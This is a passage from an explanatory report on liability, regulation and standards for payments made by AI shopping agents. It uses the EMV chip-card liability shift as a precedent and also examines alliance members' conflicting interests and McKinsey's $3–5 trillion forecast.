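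"AI providers" could also mean the companies that develop the models behind shopping apps. A flaw in one model can affect many apps, and only the developer can retrain a closed model. FBT Gibbons advises banks to seek testing information, audit rights and compensation clauses from AI companies, which generally don't face the model-risk rules that apply to banks. The developer can object that it never saw the customer's limits and didn't choose the app's safeguards. For ordinary mistakes, it makes more sense for the app's provider to pay first, then claim against the developer if the model caused the error.

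### Regulators and courts

US regulators have discussed AI agents but have not written rules for mistakes the agents make. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said on 25 September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame and stressed the value of audit trails. In a speech that month, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller said trust was the biggest barrier to shopping by agent and called liability an open problem.

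The UK is further along. In a July 2026 consultation, the Treasury asked whether its rules on consent, security checks and liability should change for payments made by agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

On 11 November, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would let customers choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every purchase, only some or none. Customers would keep their consumer rights under all three settings. If the provider had a financial interest in a purchase, it would have to disclose this and get the customer's confirmation. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal. It doesn't cover financial services, so it would leave banks' refund duties to payment law.

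In Asia, an industry group began a 12-month study in November that includes liability and compensation in six countries. *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* (Bacudo, 2026) names Mastercard, PayPal, Amazon and HSBC among the group's advisers. The group plans to submit recommendations to APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, in 2027.

No court appears to have decided who pays when a consumer's agent buys the wrong thing. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over its shopping agent, but that case concerns the agent's access to Amazon's website. An early ruling on a mistaken purchase would probably depend on the particular instructions and records, so it might not settle the matter for other agents.

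### What contracts can settle and what needs law

Alliance members could agree among themselves on who reimburses whom. For the wrong dates, a workable rule would compare three records:

- If the customer approved 12 to 14 March and the agent ordered 19 to 21 March, the agent's provider pays.
- If the agent ordered the right dates and the hotel entered the wrong ones, the hotel pays.
- If the customer approved the wrong dates on a clear screen, the customer pays.

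This would allow for honest errors, as Carr wants, without excusing every unwanted purchase. The members could also agree on what evidence to keep, how long to keep it and how quickly to pass on the news that a customer has withdrawn permission. To protect customers if a startup becomes insolvent, they could require agent providers to carry insurance or leave a deposit.

Contracts could add protection to stablecoin payments too. A wallet company could hold the $200 until check-in and return it if the hotel turned out to be fake. This would delay the hotel's payment, but hotels already wait for card money.

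Companies are already setting such terms on their own. PayPal's conditions for a new type of agent payment took effect on 23 November, according to PYMNTS's *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026). But a contract binds only those who accept it, and none of the alliance's founders is a large bank, hotel group or AI laboratory. Members also cannot contract out of Regulation E, because federal law voids agreements in which consumers waive its protections.

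Only a legislature, regulator or court can settle whether an agent is a "person" under Regulation E, whether consent to a budget is consent to each purchase, and whether stablecoin customers have a right to have errors corrected. The alliance can influence these decisions only through its planned advocacy. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB in March 2026 to update Regulation E so that customers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. The alliance could help define which agents deserve approval, but only the law could require every bank to honor that right.

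## What would make competitors adopt common rules

Common terms on losses will work only if the alliance persuades rivals to accept them. American Banker describes the alliance as an "EMV" equivalent for AI agents, a comparison Rain's announcement doesn't make. EMV is the chip-card standard, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, the companies that wrote it. It is the best-known case of competing payment companies adopting the same technical rules.

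### How chip cards spread

French banks had put chips on all their cards by the end of 1992, but they used a national design that foreign terminals couldn't read. Europay, Mastercard and Visa started work on a common specification in 1993, released a usable version in 1996, and founded EMVCo in 1999 to maintain it. A chip is harder to counterfeit than a magnetic stripe, which gives the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. The chip uses a secret key to compute a new code each time, so a copied code won't work for the next purchase.

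Shops had little reason to buy the new terminals. When a thief paid with a counterfeit card, the issuer usually bore the loss, so a merchant who upgraded would mostly have saved the bank money. The card networks changed this with a "liability shift", which moved the loss to whichever side had failed to adopt the chip. Much of Europe made the change in January 2005. Visa announced a US version in August 2011, and Mastercard followed a few months later. Both took effect in shops on 1 October 2015:

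| Customer's card | Shop's terminal | Who bears a counterfeit loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Reads only the stripe | The acquirer, which normally passes it to the merchant |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | The issuer |
| Chip | Reads chips | The issuer |
| Stripe only | Reads only the stripe | The issuer |

Adopting the chip was voluntary, but from October 2015, if a bank had issued chip cards, a shop with an old terminal took on counterfeit losses that the bank used to cover. For a shop with $1,000 of counterfeit purchases a year, a new $300 terminal would have saved nothing before that date, but would have paid for itself in about four months afterwards.

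According to Visa, about 392,000 US merchant locations accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.1 million did by December 2018. Counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded fell by 76% over roughly the same period. Fuel stations upgraded much more slowly because replacing a pump's card reader is expensive, and the networks postponed the stations' deadline from 2017 to 2020 and then to April 2021.

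Some shops bought terminals in time but couldn't switch them on because they were waiting for certification. In 2016 Visa responded by simplifying the tests and temporarily blocking counterfeit chargebacks under $25. Agent payments could have the same problem if a network's deadline arrived before merchants could get their software tested.

The EMV chip also did nothing to protect online purchases, in which the customer types in a card number. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud in the US fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Agents shop online, so the chip doesn't protect their purchases.

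### Who could apply the same pressure to agent payments

EMV needed a specification, a way to test products and a financial penalty for ignoring both. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful once someone turns broad aims into technical requirements, common tests and evidence. The alliance could help with the tests but can't penalize anyone.

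Visa and Mastercard can make competitors adopt common rules because each can change its own rules for issuers and acquirers without the alliance's permission. They have already done this for online purchases. When a customer completes a 3-D Secure check, the issuer generally bears the loss from fraud instead of the merchant, which gives merchants a reason to request the check.

A similar rule for the $300 trip might work as follows:

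- If the issuer could read the customer's $300 limit but approved a $340 charge, the issuer bears the $40.
- If the hotel received the customer's signed dates and accepted a booking for other dates, the hotel has to refund it.
- If the hotel checked the dates and they matched, it wins any dispute about them.
- If an acquirer let an impostor register under a real hotel's name, the acquirer bears the $250. It often does already.

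The third rule matters most for adoption because it rewards the hotel for doing the check. Under the second rule alone, a hotel could protect itself by refusing to receive signed dates.

The networks have less control over the company behind the agent, which is neither an issuer nor an acquirer. They can refuse to give its agents payment tokens, but that threat is more serious for a startup than for OpenAI or Google, whose customers the networks want. They have no control over a stablecoin transfer that doesn't involve a card. Chip cards raised neither problem, because everyone who handled an in-store card payment was bound by contract to the network, directly or through another company.

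### Eight groups working on agent commerce

The alliance is one of many groups, and Visa and Mastercard are active in most of those that deal with card payments:

| Group | Subject | Output by early December 2026 | Visa and Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Payments Alliance | Authorization, fraud and loyalty when agents pay | A list of founders and planned work | Both are founders |
| EMVCo | Customers' consent and budgets for card payments | A draft framework, published in September | Both are part-owners |
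| FIDO Alliance | Delegation to agents, and payments by agents | Two working groups, which started from AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Both chair the payments group |
| x402 Foundation | Stablecoin payments within web requests | A protocol in use | Not confirmed |
| Ant, Visa and Mastercard | Know Your Agent checks that work across networks | A plan that starts in Singapore | Both are partners |
| Meta and Sierra | How personal agents sign in to businesses | Draft 0.1 of the Personal Agent Protocol | Neither is a named partner |
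| Agentic AI Foundation | How agents connect to tools and to each other | Several protocols in use | Visa is a member; Mastercard not confirmed |
| Emerging Payments Association Asia | Policy for agent payments in six countries | A first meeting | Mastercard is an adviser; Visa is not |

Most of these groups cover different parts of a purchase. The Personal Agent Protocol, for example, covers only steps before payment. Meta is developing it with Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses. An agent can check stock as a guest, and once the customer signs in, they choose whether to give it read-only or write access. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that payments may be added later. Finer limits on access are also left for later, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (poppy.md, 2026), an independent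 tracker of the draft. So an agent with write access could book the hotel room, but the protocol has no way to set the $300 limit.

Meta and Sierra's protocol overlaps with Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in how a business recognizes an agent, but a business could use both. For example, a hotel could use Meta and Sierra's to sign in a loyalty member and Visa's to check the agent at checkout. Dina calls the two protocols rivals and notes that Stripe and Shopify support both, but the companies aren't necessarily hedging between competitors.

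The AI companies have made the most progress on work that doesn't involve money. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250. Its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The foundation manages the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and in August it took over Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) describes AI rivals still working on common protocols in November.

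A long list of supporters doesn't mean anyone uses a protocol. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared downloads, programming activity and other public signs of use as of 19 November, and found that the most heavily announced protocols were often not the most widely used. Developers had largely settled on MCP for access to tools and A2A for communication, but no protocol clearly led for proving an agent's identity or what a customer had allowed it to do. Edwards runs two digital identity companies, so he has a commercial interest in that gap.

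Among identity projects, Web Bot Auth had the most downloads. That is encouraging for Visa and Mastercard, which both build on it, but Web Bot Auth only lets a website identify the agent making a request, not whom the agent is acting for or what that person authorized. Those are the harder questions on the $300 trip, and the ones whose answers the alliance could still influence.

### Bareisis's case for a broad alliance

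Zil Bareisis, a director at the research firm Celent, told American Banker that it is natural for the first companies in a market to launch their own standards. He argues that these standards must eventually converge for agent payments to reach a large scale, because incompatible systems raise costs for the whole industry and undermine trust. He expects both the card networks and other companies to play a major part. He therefore thinks a group drawn from several fields is more likely to get its work adopted than any member acting alone.

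Common rules could lower costs by reducing the number of connections the industry needs. If 10 agent apps each use their own method and 1,000 merchants want to accept them all, the industry needs 10,000 connections. With one common method, each app and each merchant connects once, for a total of 1,010. A small hotel is unlikely to build even ten connections, so without a common method it would probably support only one or two large apps.

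A payment processor can build the ten connections once and offer them to all its merchants, so merchants can manage without a single common protocol. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) expects no single protocol to win and warns merchants against waiting for one, because the protocols are forming a "stack" in which each does a different job. Developers use MCP and A2A side by side, which is consistent with this view.

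But companies have to agree on some parts of the stack. Although a processor can translate one company's signature format into another's, it can't reconcile two budgets if one bank restores the limit after a refund and another doesn't. A customer's withdrawal of permission also has to reach every company that could still approve a payment. Bareisis's argument is strongest for shared facts such as budgets and permissions, and weaker for message formats.

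EMV also gives a reason to doubt that broad membership is what matters. The three companies that started it together controlled most of the international card payments it was meant to cover. Banks and shops outside the group followed because the network owners had made refusing more expensive. The alliance has 26 founders, but if Visa and Mastercard agreed on a rule for cards, the other 24 would have to follow it whenever they handled card payments, and they could do little if the two disagreed.

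A broad group may notice problems that Visa and Mastercard might miss in their own tests. Its card issuers, fraud specialists and processors could together discover, for instance, that an agent's signed limit disappears when a processor forwards the payment.

### Where the members' interests conflict

Card companies earn money when an agent pays by card, but much of the rest of the alliance would benefit if the agent used a stablecoin instead. On the $200 hotel room, a card fee of 2% plus $0.30 would cost the hotel $4.30. The issuer usually gets the largest part of a card fee, and the network takes a smaller share. Coinbase charges a tenth of a cent to process a stablecoin payment. Circle earns interest on the reserves behind its stablecoin, so it gains when people and agents hold more of it.

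The companies aren't in two neat camps. Rain earns card fees from cards that stablecoins fund. Mastercard agreed to pay up to $1.8 billion for BVNK, a stablecoin startup, according to Weiss (2026), so it would have a business to fall back on if some payments left its card network. Still, a few possible rules would expose the conflict:

| Possible rule | Who would like it | Who would resist it |
|---|---|---|
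| Every agent payment must allow disputes | Card networks and issuers, which already have a process | Stablecoin companies, which would have to build one |
| The agent must choose the payment method that costs the merchant least | Stablecoin companies and merchants | Card networks and issuers |
| The agent must use the customer's preferred card unless told otherwise | Card networks, issuers and customers who collect rewards | Stablecoin companies and many merchants |
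| Every payment must show which agent made it | Most members | Companies whose users want privacy |

The members will probably agree most easily on the last rule, because it doesn't decide who gets paid. They could also agree on how to write down a spending limit. The choice of payment method is worth more money, and an alliance that needs broad consent may not make a rule about it.

An open standard can leave the choice of payment method to whoever controls the software around it. Neely (2026) argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that such standards seldom collect fees themselves, and that the money goes to the companies that run discovery, set the default permissions, see each session or carry the liability. Most customers accept recommended settings, so if an agent pays by card by default, the card networks will get most of its purchases without any rule requiring it. Agent developers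 choose these defaults, and no leading AI laboratory belongs to the alliance.

Companies absent from the alliance already take part in other groups. FIDO's group on delegation has chairs from Google and OpenAI and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, according to the FIDO Alliance. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that American Express and JPMorgan Chase had joined it in February, and Stripe followed in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). HSBC and J.P. Morgan advise the Asian group, Bacudo reports, though taking part doesn't commit them to its recommendations. A bank with few payment specialists may reasonably decide that it already belongs to enough groups.

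OpenAI also has its own Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it lists among its contributions to open infrastructure. If the alliance produced a different method for a step this protocol already covers, OpenAI would have to support a second system and would want a commercial reason to do so. Visa and Mastercard could offer access to customers' existing cards as an incentive.

### Competition law

Common standards require competitors to cooperate, which competition law generally allows when the result helps customers. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) argues that joint work among AI companies, including standards-setting, can promote competition and make companies more efficient. A common way to express a $300 limit would do both, because a small agent developer could reach the same merchants as a large one.

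Competitors that adopt common rules risk being sued for collusion, as happened after the US liability shift. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover all moved counterfeit losses to merchants in October 2015. Merchants sued in 2016, alleging that the networks had conspired to make the change together so that none could compete by offering better terms. Visa and Mastercard agreed in 2025 to pay about $200 million to settle the claims.

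That lawsuit is awkward for the alliance because a coordinated rule on losses would be the strongest incentive for companies to adopt its work. It would be safer for the members to agree on the evidence, such as a signed record of the customer's dates, and let each network decide separately who pays when it is missing. Visa might make the hotel pay from January, and Mastercard might choose a different rule or date. Merchants would face more complicated terms, but the networks would still compete over them.

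If a standard becomes necessary for accepting agents' payments, a company that can't join the alliance or license its patents could complain that its rivals have shut it out. A charter with published membership criteria would help the alliance answer such a complaint.

### What McKinsey's forecast counts

In its announcement, Rain justifies acting now by citing a forecast from the consulting firm McKinsey of $3 trillion to $5 trillion in global agentic commerce by 2030. McKinsey's October 2025 report *The agentic commerce opportunity* describes this as revenue that agents "orchestrate" and attributes up to $1 trillion of it to US consumer retail. The figure is the value of the goods sold, and payment companies would earn only a small percentage of it. "Orchestrate" can also cover purchases in which an agent finds a product and the customer buys it in the ordinary way, which wouldn't need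 most of the systems that the alliance wants to improve.

McKinsey presents the range as what the market could reach, not as its most likely size. Others tend to omit this caution when they repeat the number. The FIDO Alliance, for example, cites only the upper end and attributes it to "some analysts".

McKinsey expects rapid growth because agents use the same websites, software connections and loyalty programs as people, according to a passage quoted in American Banker. Stores therefore wouldn't have to build a separate internet for agents. But websites still block many agents as bots, and an agent that checks out as a guest gets no loyalty benefits. If the forecast depends on easy access to existing stores, it depends partly on the industry solving the problems the alliance was set up to work on.

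Current purchases are far smaller. Mastercard estimated in May 2026 that they made up 0.2% of global e-commerce by value. That is $13 billion a year if the world spends about $6.5 trillion online annually. Purchases would have to grow roughly 230-fold to reach $3 trillion in 2030, almost quadrupling every year for four years. To reach $5 trillion, they would have to multiply by about 4.4 each year.

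The comparison is rough because Mastercard counted purchases made through agents, while McKinsey's category is wider. If online sales grow by 8% a year, they will reach about $8.8 trillion in 2030. For the forecast to hold, agents would have to orchestrate 34% to 57% of that total, assuming all their purchases are online. This is conceivable if "orchestrate" includes advice, but much harder to believe if the agent also has to pay.

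Known spending by agents through Rain and x402 is tiny by comparison. Sophia Goldberg of Rain told American Banker that agentic commerce is "very early" and that everyone is asking when the big volume will arrive.

### Agents that can already buy

The number of people who could let an agent buy something is growing much faster than these figures suggest. Meta launched its Muse agent in early September 2026, and Dina reports that it pays with saved cards through Stripe's Link wallet. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts a customer connects.

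The number of accounts doesn't show how much people buy through agents, and neither company has published how much its agents spend. But if 10 million Muse users each let it spend $100 a month, the total would be $12 billion a year, almost as much as all agent purchases under Mastercard's estimate. One popular product could therefore nearly double the market within months. Reaching $3 trillion would require about a billion people each spending $250 a month.

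Consumers' interest in shopping agents depends heavily on how much control they would give up. PYMNTS's *AI Shopping Agents Put New Pressure on Payments Companies* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which 48% were at least somewhat interested in having agents shop for groceries or plan meals, and 44% in using them to buy gifts. In Mastercard's survey, only 9% were open to an agent buying on its own within set limits. Different people answered different questions, so the results can't be compared precisely, but interest in help with shopping is a poor guide to how many people will let an agent pay.

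Sherri Haymond, a Mastercard executive, argues for the alliance's early start by warning of the danger "that innovation outpaces alignment". The costs also favor an early start. US merchants had to replace millions of terminals to accept chips, but a shop that uses Shopify or Stripe might get a new agent check through a software update. Changing a format is also cheaper before thousands of companies have built on it.

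The low volume weakens the financial pressure, though. When US networks announced their liability shift, counterfeit cards were already causing issuers heavy losses, and the theft of about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013 made the cost obvious. Agents' mistakes don't yet produce losses on that scale. Agents account for 0.2% of online sales, so a bank can refund the occasional wrong hotel booking for less than it would cost to rebuild its approval system. Visa and Mastercard could set a deadline before the losses grow, but their issuers and merchants would have to pay for the work before knowing whether the customers will come.
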